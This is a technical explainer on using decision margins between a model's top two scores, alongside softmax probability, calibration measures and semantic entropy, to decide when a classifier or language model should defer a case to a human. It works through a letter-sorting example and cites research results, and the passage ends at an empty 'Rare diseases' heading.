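# Using decision margins inside models to trigger deferral to humans

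## Selective prediction and deferral

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases it is likely to get right and withholds an answer on the rest. Withholding an answer is called abstention, and deferral also passes the case to a person or another system. Suppose an office uses a model to send each incoming letter to one of three departments. For one letter, the model scores billing at 4.1, contracts at 4.0 and complaints at 1.0. Billing leads by only 0.1, so the software passes the letter to a clerk, who picks the department.

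A decision margin is the difference in score between the leading option and its closest rival, such as 0.1. A small margin suggests that the choice is unsettled, so it could be used to trigger deferral to a human. But a model may be wrong with a wide margin or right with a small one, and the more often this happens, the less reliable the trigger is.

People and software divided work this way before today's language models. Staff at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) once read every written account of a workplace injury in its survey and assigned each one six codes. In 2014, software trained on their earlier work assigned just over a quarter of the occupation codes. The bureau was then on course to automate nearly half of all codes, excluding secondary ones, for the 2016 data.

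### Logits, activations and probes

The raw scores in the letter example are logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little without other logits to compare it with. The softmax function turns a set of logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the outputs add up to 1. For the letter above, billing gets 0.51, contracts 0.46 and complaints 0.02. For a second letter with logits of 4.8, 1.0 and 0.0, billing would get 0.97.

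In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested models built to take a list of options described in words and return a probability for each. Brom observed that software tends to act on these probabilities as if they were guarantees.

A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces its logits. Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and the final state of that vector determines the logits. Activations may therefore hold information about a choice that the logits do not show.

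A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts something about the case, here whether the model's answer is right. Researchers train it on past cases with known outcomes. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a probe of roughly 10,000 parameters to language models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and used it to cut off chains of reasoning that were unlikely to end in a right answer.

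### The predictor and the selector

A selective predictor is a pair of functions. The predictor f produces an answer f(x) for the input x. The selector g determines whether that answer goes out, usually by comparing a confidence score s(x) with a threshold τ:

g(x) = 1 (answer) if s(x) > τ

g(x) = 0 (abstain or defer) otherwise

Many things can serve as s(x): the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the top option; a decision margin; a model's own statement of how sure it is; the output of a probe. Replacing one with another leaves every answer of f as it was and changes only which cases the person sees. (Learning to defer, a related approach, also takes account of how well the person is likely to do.) Two quantities describe the result:

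coverage = cases with s(x) > τ ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers with s(x) > τ ÷ cases with s(x) > τ

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and gives the person more work. If the score is any good, it also lowers the selective risk.

Selective prediction, which the older literature calls the reject option, goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rule for rejection and relates the probability of error to the probability of rejection. The rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the name "selective classification", defined it as a pair (f, g) of a classifier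 and a selector, and studied what they called the risk-coverage trade-off. In their noise-free setting, the best selector rejected every input on which any two classifiers consistent with the training data disagreed, rather than thresholding a confidence score.

Chow's analysis assumed that the true probabilities were known, but a real model only estimates them. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the best strategy has the same form whether the designer sets a penalty for each rejection, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. The system accepts cases in order of increasing expected loss, up to a cut-off. A score that ranks cases in this order is enough to build the strategy, even if its values are not accurate estimates of the loss.

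### Ten cases

Ten answers from the sorting model are listed in descending order of confidence. Seven are right (R) and three are wrong (W). Each row shows what happens if the threshold is just below that case's confidence, so that the model answers that case and all those above it.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | R | 10% | 0 | 0% |
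| 2 | 0.98 | R | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | R | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.96 | R | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.95 | W | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.94 | R | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.93 | R | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.92 | W | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.91 | R | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.90 | W | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which does not rise steadily. The risk is 20% at 50% coverage but 14% at 70%, so an office that stopped at 50% would send its clerk two more files than at 70% and have a higher error rate on the rest.

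The area under the curve, AURC, condenses it into one number. For N cases it is the average of the selective risks in the table:

AURC = (risk at rank 1 + risk at rank 2 + … + risk at rank N) ÷ N

The AURC here is 0.128, and lower is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses a random order as its baseline. The expected risk of a random order equals the overall error rate at every coverage, which gives an AURC of 0.30 for these ten cases. A perfect order, with the three errors ranked last, would give 0.065 rather than zero because all three errors still count at full coverage.

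AURC therefore depends on both the predictor's accuracy and how well the score ranks its answers. A more accurate model can have a lower AURC even if its score ranks answers less well. For this reason, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, hold the predictor fixed whenever they compare scores.

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often someone would win by betting that the right answer in such a pair has the higher confidence. The seven right and three wrong answers in the ten cases form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Four right answers rank above the wrong one at rank 5, six above the one at rank 8 and seven above the one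 at rank 10, so the right answer ranks higher in 17 of the 21 pairs. This gives an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect order.

### Ranking, calibration and a kept error rate

A high AUROC or a low AURC shows that a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It does not imply that the score is a true probability or that a threshold on it will keep the error rate below a promised level, though people often infer both.

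Ranking concerns which cases the model keeps, and a model can keep the right number of cases but choose the wrong ones. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained language models to choose, before attempting a problem, between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. After one kind of training, a 4-billion-parameter model chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems. It could solve 81.8% of them in at least one of five attempts, so the overall rate was almost exactly right. Yet only 79.0% of the individual choices were correct, compared with about 71% for random choices made at the same rate.

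Tied probabilities also limit how well answers can be ranked for deferral. Jev, one of the models in Brom's study, returns probabilities rounded to two decimals. Of 1,000 requests in Portuguese, 728 received a probability of 1.00, and four of those answers were wrong. No threshold on this probability can defer those four without also deferring the other 724.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A score is perfectly calibrated if, among all the cases that receive 0.8, 80% of the answers are right, and likewise for every other value:

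P(answer is right | s(x) = t) = t for every t

It describes groups of cases and leaves open which members of the group are wrong. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

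With bins of width 0.1, all ten cases in the table fall into the top bin. Their mean confidence is 0.945 and their accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.245 and the model is heavily overconfident. Subtracting 0.245 from every score puts five cases between 0.7 and 0.8 and five between 0.6 and 0.7. In each bin, mean confidence then differs from accuracy by 0.075, so the ECE drops to 0.075. The cases keep the same order, so the AUROC, the AURC and the whole risk-coverage curve do not change. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and merging these two would bring it to zero without changing any score. Brom adds that ECE tends to come out too high when there are few cases per bin.

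The reverse failure occurs if each of the ten cases has a confidence of 0.70. The ECE is then zero, but the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold either accepts every case or defers every case. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. Language models they trained with a reward derived from AURC reached a better trade-off between risk and coverage than models whose reward targeted calibration.

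Measurements on real systems agree with the arithmetic. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals and finds ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. The pooled ECEs come from different sets of questions for each signal, which somewhat weakens the comparison. But the paper also reports that agreement among a model's repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of its verbalized confidence, where resolution is how much accuracy differs between high and low scores.

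Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, examined temperature scaling, the common remedy for overconfidence, which divides all logits by one constant. Recalibration can change which cases a model accepts at a given coverage only if it changes how the model ranks them by confidence. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly because softmax depends on all the logits. On three image classifiers, it improved the expected calibration error but left the gap between the model's ranking and a perfect one largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, reduced that gap the most.

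Whether a model keeps to a promised error rate depends on both the score and the fixed threshold, and has to be tested on later cases. Taken at face value, the scores in the table imply that the model errs on at most one in ten of the cases at 0.90 or above, but it errs on three in ten. Moving all three errors to the bottom of the table would make the ranking perfect but leave the error rate unchanged, because all ten cases would still pass the threshold.

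An operator can set the threshold from observed results instead of taking the score at face value. If the office tolerates an error rate of 15%, the lowest qualifying threshold in the table is between 0.92 and 0.93, where one of the seven accepted files was an error. Seven files are thin evidence, since two errors in the next seven would be a rate of 29% for that group.

Larger samples do not solve this problem. Brom used this method to pick the lowest threshold that met a target accuracy on a calibration sample, then checked it on the full set of cases the sample came from. With samples of 1,000, when the target was strict enough to matter, the threshold missed it in 39% to 53% of repeated draws. The search stops as soon as the estimated accuracy reaches the target, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it. In 147 of 190 evaluations, the method missed the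 target in clearly more than the allowed 5% of draws.

Perfect calibration would solve this in principle, because a threshold of 0.8 would then keep errors among accepted cases below 20%, as Luo and colleagues point out. But an average over all cases can hide badly calibrated groups. One version of Laya, an open-weight model that Brom also tested, had an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall but 0.312 on those about dates and times. An office that received mostly date and time requests could not rely on a threshold based on the overall figure.

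## The gap between the two highest output scores

The top-two margin is the highest logit minus the second-highest:

m = z(1) − z(2)

The numbers in brackets are ranks, so z(1) is the highest logit and z(2) is the second highest. The two letters in the softmax example have margins of 0.1 and 3.8, and the third option doesn't affect either margin.

The margin can also be read as a statement about probabilities. Softmax divides every option's result by the same sum, so the sum cancels out of the ratio between two probabilities:

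p(1) ÷ p(2) = e^z(1) ÷ e^z(2) = e^(z(1) − z(2))

log(p(1) ÷ p(2)) = z(1) − z(2)

The margin is therefore the log-odds of the highest-scoring output against the second-highest. A margin of 0.1 means odds of about 1.1 to 1, and a margin of 3.8 means odds of about 45 to 1. Software that receives only probabilities can recover the margin by taking logarithms if the probabilities have enough decimal places. It cannot do so from 1.00 and 0.00, which a model like Jev returns for many requests.

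The softmax margin, p(1) − p(2), is different from the logit margin. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) lists it among the scores that can be computed from logits. The softmax margin can never exceed 1, so it barely separates cases near certainty. With two options, logit margins of 7 and 14 give softmax margins that differ by less than 0.002.

Liang and colleagues also define a geometric margin, which comes from an older kind of classifier, the support vector machine. The last layer of a network holds a weight vector w for each option, and it computes the option's logit by multiplying w with the vector h that the earlier layers produced and adding a constant b. An option with a long weight vector tends to get large logits, positive or negative, for that reason alone. The geometric margin removes this effect by dividing each logit by the length of its weight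 vector before taking the gap:

d = (w · h + b) ÷ length of w

geometric margin = d(1) − d(2)

Dividing each logit by the length of its weight vector can change which option leads. If the weight vector for billing has length 1.0 and the one for contracts has length 0.8, logits of 4.1 and 4.0 become 4.1 and 5.0, so contracts leads even though the model still answers billing. Computing the geometric margin also requires the last layer's weights, which are unavailable to someone who sees only the model's outputs. The two margins performed about equally well in most of the experiments by Liang and colleagues. They add that the usual training loss favors the top-two margin because, when one rival is much closer than the rest, reducing the loss amounts to widening the gap between the right option's logit and that rival's. Below, "the margin" means the top-two margin.

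### Reading zip codes

The idea dates back at least to the first practical neural networks for reading handwriting. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained on zip code digits from mail handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. The network had ten outputs, one per digit, and training pushed the output for the right digit towards +1 and the others towards −1. The system accepted a reading only if the highest output was above one threshold, the second-highest was below another, and the difference between them was above a third threshold.

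The network misclassified 3.4% of a test set of 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits. Rejecting 5.7% of the digits lowered the error rate to 1%. For the handwritten digits alone, reaching 1% required rejecting 9%. These rejection rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because Le Cun and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test set. About half of the errors arose because earlier software had cut the digits out of the zip code badly, and another quarter because the test set had the wrong label. A wide gap does not prevent labeling errors, since a network that reads a mislabeled digit correctly is still counted as wrong.

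Liang and colleagues cite this system as the only earlier use of the margin for rejection they found, but the gap was just one of its three conditions, and the outputs were not logits. The paper does not explain why the gap should work.

### Multiplying every logit by a constant

Liang and colleagues give a reason that concerns the scale of the logits. Suppose the office now has six departments. For letter A, the model returns probabilities of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01, with almost nothing for the other three. For letter B, it returns 0.45 for one department and 0.11 for each of the other five. Letter A is safer to answer by maximum softmax probability, but B is safer by the margin, which is log(0.52 ÷ 0.47) = 0.10 for A and log(0.45 ÷ 0.11) = 1.41 for B.

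Now multiply every logit by the same positive constant, λ. (Temperature scaling does this with λ = 1 ÷ temperature.) The leading option stays in the lead, so the model's answers and its accuracy do not change. The scores change as follows:

| λ | Maximum softmax probability, A | Maximum softmax probability, B | Margin, A | Margin, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
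| 2 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 5.64 |

B overtakes A on maximum softmax probability somewhere between λ = 1.2 and λ = 1.25. An office that used this score to choose one of the two letters to answer automatically would choose A at the original scale and B at twice that scale, even though the model and letters are unchanged. B has the larger margin at every scale because the margins all grow by the same factor.

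The reversal comes from the way softmax adds up the rivals. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the leader's term gives:

maximum softmax probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ × gap to 2nd) + e^(−λ × gap to 3rd) + …)

Every rival adds a term to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower probability. When λ is small, each term is close to 1, even for a distant rival, so letter B's five distant rivals add more to the sum than letter A's single close rival. As λ grows, the terms for distant rivals shrink much faster than those for close ones. At λ = 1, B's rivals add 1.22 to the sum and A's add 0.92. At λ = 2, B's add 0.30 and A's add 0.82.

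As λ keeps growing, the runner-up's term outweighs all the others, and only the gap to the runner-up matters. Liang and colleagues proved that in this limit, maximum softmax probability orders cases exactly as the margin does, and so do two other scores computed from the softmax probabilities, including entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. They point out that no scale between the extremes is the natural one. Someone could therefore make a softmax score look better or worse in a comparison just by rescaling the logits. Rescaling doesn't change how the margin orders cases.

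### Four clouds of points

Liang and colleagues illustrate the argument with an artificial problem in which the best possible classifier is known. Points on a plane come from four overlapping round clouds, one in each quadrant, and the task is to tell which cloud a point came from. The best rule is to name the quadrant the point is in, so the decision boundaries are the two axes. All four weight vectors have length 1, so the geometric margin and the top-two margin are identical.

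At 80% coverage, the margin rejected the points closest to the axes, while maximum softmax probability rejected the points closest to the origin. For example, a point at (0.3, 0.3) is nearer the origin than a point at (1.2, 0.2), but farther from a boundary. With the logits unchanged, the first point has a maximum softmax probability of 0.37 and a margin of 0.42, while the second has a maximum softmax probability of 0.48 and a margin of 0.28. Because the shape of the clouds is known, we can calculate the true probability that each answer is right. It is 0.89 for the first point and 0.87 for the second, so only the margin ranks them correctly.

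The margin kept its advantage when Liang and colleagues moved every point at random by up to 0.5 in each direction. With shifts of up to 2, which mixed the clouds thoroughly, the margin was no longer better at high coverage. They consider this case less worrying because nobody would want to deploy such a poor classifier.

The example is less favorable to the margin than it looks. Each cloud has a variance of 0.15, so the true probabilities are the softmax of the logits multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7. Liang and colleagues tried multipliers of 0.1, 1, 2 and 4, so every softmax score in the comparison was underconfident. At 6.7, maximum softmax probability would equal the true chance of being right, and no other score could do better on average. The example does show that the margin comes close to the best order without anyone having to find the right multiplier.

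The scale matters much more on some real tasks than on others. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested software that ranks 8,553 diseases by how well they fit a patient's recorded findings. Its first choice was right for 25.4% of 4,780 patients with very rare diseases, and for 81.0% of the tenth of cases with the widest margins. They then turned the scores into probabilities at temperatures from 0.25 to 50 and selected the tenth with the highest maximum softmax probability. Accuracy ranged from 34.9% to 80.3%, and they could identify the best temperature, 3, only after seeing the results.

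Rounding causes part of that range. In theory, a very low temperature should rank cases in the same order as the margin. But at a temperature of 0.5, so many probabilities were so close to 1 that they rounded to the same value, and 60.5% of the cases were tied. The margin avoids this problem because it is calculated without softmax.

The scale hardly mattered on another task, for which Jiang and colleagues also used a language model to match 12,741 medical terms in scientific texts with entries in a standard vocabulary. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability stayed between 0.791 and 0.802 as the temperature fell from 1 to 0.02, and the margin's AUROC was 0.796. Rabanser and Papernot also found that temperature scaling had a small effect with image classifiers.

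### Changes that do affect the margin

The argument applies only when the logits in every case are multiplied by the same constant. If the multiplier varies between cases, the order of the margins can change too. For example, multiplying only letter A's logits by 15 would raise its margin from 0.10 to about 1.5, above letter B's 1.41.

Networks can produce such differences by themselves. Apart from the constant b, a logit is the product of a weight vector and the vector h, so if one input's h points in the same direction as another's but is twice as long, its margin is twice as wide. The extra width could be useful information or noise. In the matching task, Jiang and colleagues divided each term's scores by their standard deviation, which removes differences in scale between cases. The margin's AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.738, so the differences had been informative in this task.

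Cattelan and Silva found the opposite for many image classifiers. They centered each image's logits on zero, divided them by a measure of their overall size, and used the largest result as the confidence score. Across 84 classifiers, this often gave considerably better selective prediction than maximum softmax probability. With maximum softmax probability, EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate never fell below 5% at any coverage. With a tuned confidence score, it reached 2% while answering 55.3% of the images. Tuning requires a few labeled examples, and for some classifiers one per class was enough for large gains.

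Adding the same number to all of a case's scores doesn't change the margin, even if the number differs between cases. When Jiang and colleagues shifted each case's matching scores by a random amount in this way, the margin's AUROC stayed at 0.796, while the highest raw score's AUROC fell as low as 0.531. This is a reason not to use the highest logit alone as a trigger, but it isn't a reason to prefer the margin to maximum softmax probability, because softmax also cancels these shifts.

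Rescaling the logits can also change which cases fall below a fixed threshold, even though the order of the cases stays the same. Suppose the office defers every letter with a margin below 1. Letter B, with a margin of 1.41, goes out automatically. If the developer then halves all the logits to make the model less overconfident, B's margin drops to 0.70 and the letter goes to the clerk, along with every other letter whose margin was between 1 and 2. Halving the threshold restores the earlier decisions exactly. If the office switches to a new model, however, no single factor converts the old threshold into a new one, so the office has to choose the threshold again using cases with known answers.

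### When maximum softmax probability is the better score

So far, the case for the margin is that it works without the right scale. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) asked which score would be best if the probabilities could be trusted. They treat deferral as a statistical test between the hypotheses that the model's answer is right and that it is wrong. For an input x, let p_c(x) be how common such inputs are among the cases the model gets right, and p_w(x) how common they are among those it gets wrong. The best rule, by a result Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, is to accept x if the ratio p_c(x) ÷ p_w(x) is above a cut-off. No other rule that rejects the same share of right answers accepts fewer wrong ones. Any score that ranks cases in the same order as this ratio is equally good.

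The link to a model's probabilities is Bayes' rule. If q(x) is the true probability that the answer to x is right, and a is the model's overall accuracy, then:

q(x) ÷ (1 − q(x)) = (p_c(x) ÷ p_w(x)) × (a ÷ (1 − a))

The last factor is the same for every case, so ranking cases by q(x) gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio. Maximum softmax probability is therefore an optimal score if it equals q(x), as Chow's rule also implies. This condition is stricter than calibration as defined earlier, because the probability must be right for every input, not only on average over cases with the same score.

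To see where the margin stands, let L be the probability left over for all options below the top two. Then:

p(1) ÷ p(2) = [p(1) ÷ (1 − p(1))] × [1 + L ÷ p(2)]

The left side is the margin in the form of odds. The first bracket is the odds that the answer is right, assuming the probabilities are correct, and it gives the optimal order. The second bracket is a distortion that grows with L, the probability left over. For letter A, L is 0.01 and the distortion is a factor of 1.02. For letter B, L is 0.44, four times the runner-up's 0.11, and the factor is 5. B's margin is wide because the leader is far ahead of each rival, but the right department is still more likely to be one of the rivals than the leader.

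If the probabilities are correct, ranking by the margin therefore sends the wrong letter to the clerk. The model would misdirect an average of 48 out of 100 letters like A and 55 out of 100 like B. An office that ranks by the margin would have the model answer the B letters and send the A letters to the clerk, which would produce seven more errors per hundred letters answered than if it did the reverse.

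With only two options, L is zero and the distortion disappears. Maximum softmax probability and the margin then rank all cases identically at any scale, so either can trigger deferral with the same result, apart from rounding. Heng and Soh state that with more options the margin is also optimal if L is much smaller than p(2), but their proof shows only that it is approximately optimal. To support the assumption that L is this small, they point out that image classifiers usually have the right label among their top five guesses. This is weak support, because letter B would pass the same test even though its L is four times p(2). Its five most likely departments hold 89% of the probability.

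Real models are rarely calibrated for every input, so experiments are needed to find which score works better. Heng and Soh tested a highly accurate classifier called EVA on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The margin did better, with an AURC of 0.0233 against 0.0332 for maximum softmax probability. It could not have done so much better unless the classifier's probabilities were wrong in a way that affected the ranking. For a language model that predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews, maximum softmax probability did slightly better, with 0.122 against 0.124 for the margin. Both comparisons used test data similar to the training data.

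Maximum softmax probability should therefore do better when a model's probabilities are accurate case by case and many cases, like letter B, have a good deal of probability spread over minor options. The margin should do better when the scale of the logits is wrong or unknown and most errors are confusions between the two leading options. An office cannot tell from a model's outputs which situation it is in. The model would give the same probabilities for letters A and B whether those probabilities were correct, which would make A the safer letter to answer, or the true probabilities were those in the row for λ = 2, which would make B safer.

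Jiang and colleagues proved a related result about the margin and the highest raw score. They constructed two situations in which a model returns the same scores and is right equally often. In one, accepting the half of the cases with the widest margins gives no errors, while accepting the half with the highest raw scores gives a 50% error rate. In the other, the reverse is true. Nobody can tell these situations apart from the scores alone, so an office choosing between the two measures has to compare them on letters whose correct department it already knows.

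## Choosing the options to compare, and cases where none is right

A margin requires at least two distinct options that one model has scored on the same scale. Suppose the office's list included both "billing" and "invoices" as names for one department. A letter about an invoice might score 4.1 for the first and 4.0 for the second, giving a margin of 0.1 even though the choice of department was settled. Merging the two names before computing the margin would fix this.

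### Fixed lists

A classifier's list of options is built into its last layer, which produces one logit per option, and training puts these logits on the same scale. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that developers gave earlier language models such as BERT a layer like this, which could assign probabilities only to the available options. The drawback is that the classifier also produces a leading department and a margin for a job application sent to the office, even if none of the three departments handles applications.

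A chat model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For a multiple-choice question, software can label the options A, B and C and compare the logits of those three tokens at the start of the reply. This works only if the reply would begin with one of the labels. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities were a very poor guide to the written answers of models trained to follow instructions, and warned especially about sensitive questions, which a model may refuse to answer. A model about to write "I'm sorry" still has logits for A, B and C, but the gap between them doesn't reflect its actual reply.

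Ranking software scores every entry in a catalogue against one query, as in the study of 8,553 diseases. The scores need not be probabilities, but the two leading entries must be real alternatives. Jiang and colleagues checked this for a collection of scientific abstracts and found that the two leading abstracts shared 7.3% of their content words, compared with 3.0% for a random pair. None of the pairs were near-duplicates.

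A language model calls a tool by writing a name from a fixed list, such as forward_letter, followed by details that may be free text, such as an address. Software has to score each name as a whole, because forward_letter and forward_invoice may begin with the same tokens. A wide margin between two tools does not show that the address is right. A detail with only a few permitted values, such as the three departments, has its own list and its own margin.

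### Free text

If the office asks a chat model to name the department in its own words, "Contracts", "The contracts department" and "This one is for contracts" are all the same answer. These wordings split that answer's probability, so the gap between the two most likely strings may be small even if the model would choose contracts every time. Longer wordings also tend to get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number that is at most 1.

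Looking only at the first token does not solve this, since a reply that begins with "The" could go on to name any department. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on math problems. Forcing it to begin with less likely tokens, down to the 20th most likely, hardly changed how often it solved the problem, so the wide margin was mostly about how to start the sentence.

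In short factual answers, the first token that carries content can indicate whether the answer is correct. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skipped punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:" and measured how concentrated the probabilities were at the next token. Across three small models and two sets of 1,000 questions, this measure had a mean AUROC of 0.820. Agreement among ten further answers had a mean of 0.793 and required about eleven times as much generation. The difference was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons. The measure also used the top 100 tokens instead of the top two, so the result supports measuring confidence at that position more than it supports using the margin. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, likewise found that signals of correctness were concentrated in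 the tokens of the answer itself. Software can compute the margin at a single token when the reply depends on one, such as a digit in an amount, but a long explanation usually has no such token.

Software could instead have the model answer several times and treat those answers as the options. Jiang and colleagues drew ten answers from a model with 7 billion parameters for each of 600 cases. The two highest-scoring answers were identical strings in 87.7% of cases, so there was no distinct runner-up. The gap between the top two answers had an AUROC of 0.409, and the uncertainty range included chance.

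### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy deals with different wordings by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing, then measuring how spread out the groups are. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a second model estimates whether one answer implies another and whether the reverse holds, and two answers share a group if both probabilities exceed 0.5. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If p(c) is the share of samples in group c, then:

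semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p(c) × log p(c))

The entropy is zero if every sample is in one group. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model answering a question about the capital of Canada with "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". These four answers form three groups with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.5 bits.

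The groups also provide a list of distinct options. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, define a top-two margin as the probability of the most likely group minus that of the runner-up. For the Canadian example, the estimate is 0.25. Like the softmax margin, this is a gap between probabilities, and software has to estimate it from a few samples. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less likely answer will lead in about 17% of sets of ten samples and tie in another 20%. The leading answer's share of the samples also tends to overstate its probability, because the same samples are used to select the answer and measure its share. Wang and colleagues correct this by measuring the share in a fresh set of samples.

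Grouping can reveal disagreement that a single answer doesn't show. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that answered D to a multiple-choice question with almost no uncertainty in its token probabilities. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for an entropy of 1.92 bits. This was above the threshold, so the question went to a larger model, which correctly answered B. However, samples drawn from the original token probabilities would almost all have been D, so the sampling must have differed in some way, perhaps by using a higher temperature.

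Semantic entropy fails when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on seven sets of questions, with ten samples per question in most cases. Among the questions that led to false or made-up answers, 39% to 99%, depending on the set, had a semantic entropy of zero because all their samples were grouped as having the same meaning. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across the seven sets, often no better than chance.

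Part of the problem was that Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by their embeddings, which can put two amounts that differ by one digit in the same group. On handwritten checks, a version that kept the degree of similarity between answers raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.77. A score based on how much token probabilities varied between samples beat standard semantic entropy on all seven sets, though only narrowly on one. Neither approach can detect an error that the model repeats with consistently high token probabilities.

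High entropy does not always indicate an error either. One question in these tests was how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers included 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) handles such questions by adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group and dropping groups with a total below 0.1. This leaves a short list of answers that the model gives with substantial probability.

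The wording of the prompt can also limit how many alternatives appear. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), several models answered survey questions 200 times each. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked to name the most important problem, paraphrasing the prompt more than doubled the entropy of its answers, while changing only spaces and punctuation had little effect. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, paraphrasing the same question lowered the entropy slightly. For at least some models, ten identical answers to one prompt may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem.

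Sampling also takes a lot of computation. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models Using Diversion Decoding* (2026), semantic entropy required generating ten times as much text as a single answer. It scored 4.9 percentage points higher on one Llama model, and 2.0 points higher on another, than an entropy measure that needed only one answer.

### What subtraction removes

In the Canadian example, the right answer, Ottawa, is not in any group, so the leader is wrong however wide its margin. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between correctness, meaning that the leading option is right, and presence, meaning that at least one option on the list is right. They write each score as the sum of a part that all the options share for that case, b, and a part specific to the option, r:

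score = b + r

top score = b + r(1)

margin = (b + r(1)) − (b + r(2)) = r(1) − r(2)

Suppose the office uses software that adds up points for the words a letter has in common with each department's description. A long letter collects points for every department, which raises b. Three letters might have these scores, with billing in the lead and contracts second:

| Letter | b | r, billing | r, contracts | Top score | Margin |
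|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: long, about an invoice and a contract | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| D: short, about an invoice | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| E: job application that mentions an invoice | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Letter C has the highest top score because it is long, but the margin correctly identifies it as the least settled choice. D and E have the same margin, even though E is a job application, which no department handles. E differs from D in its low b, which the subtraction removes.

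Other comparisons among the options have the same weakness. Subtracting the average score from the top score also cancels b, as does any weighted sum of the scores whose weights add up to zero. Softmax over the listed options cancels it too, so maximum softmax probability cannot distinguish D from E on this basis.

The top score still includes b, which may reflect irrelevant features such as length as well as how well the list fits the case. Letter C would still have a high top score if neither department handled it. A high top score is therefore a good sign that the right option is on the list only if the irrelevant part of b is small.

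### Rare diseases

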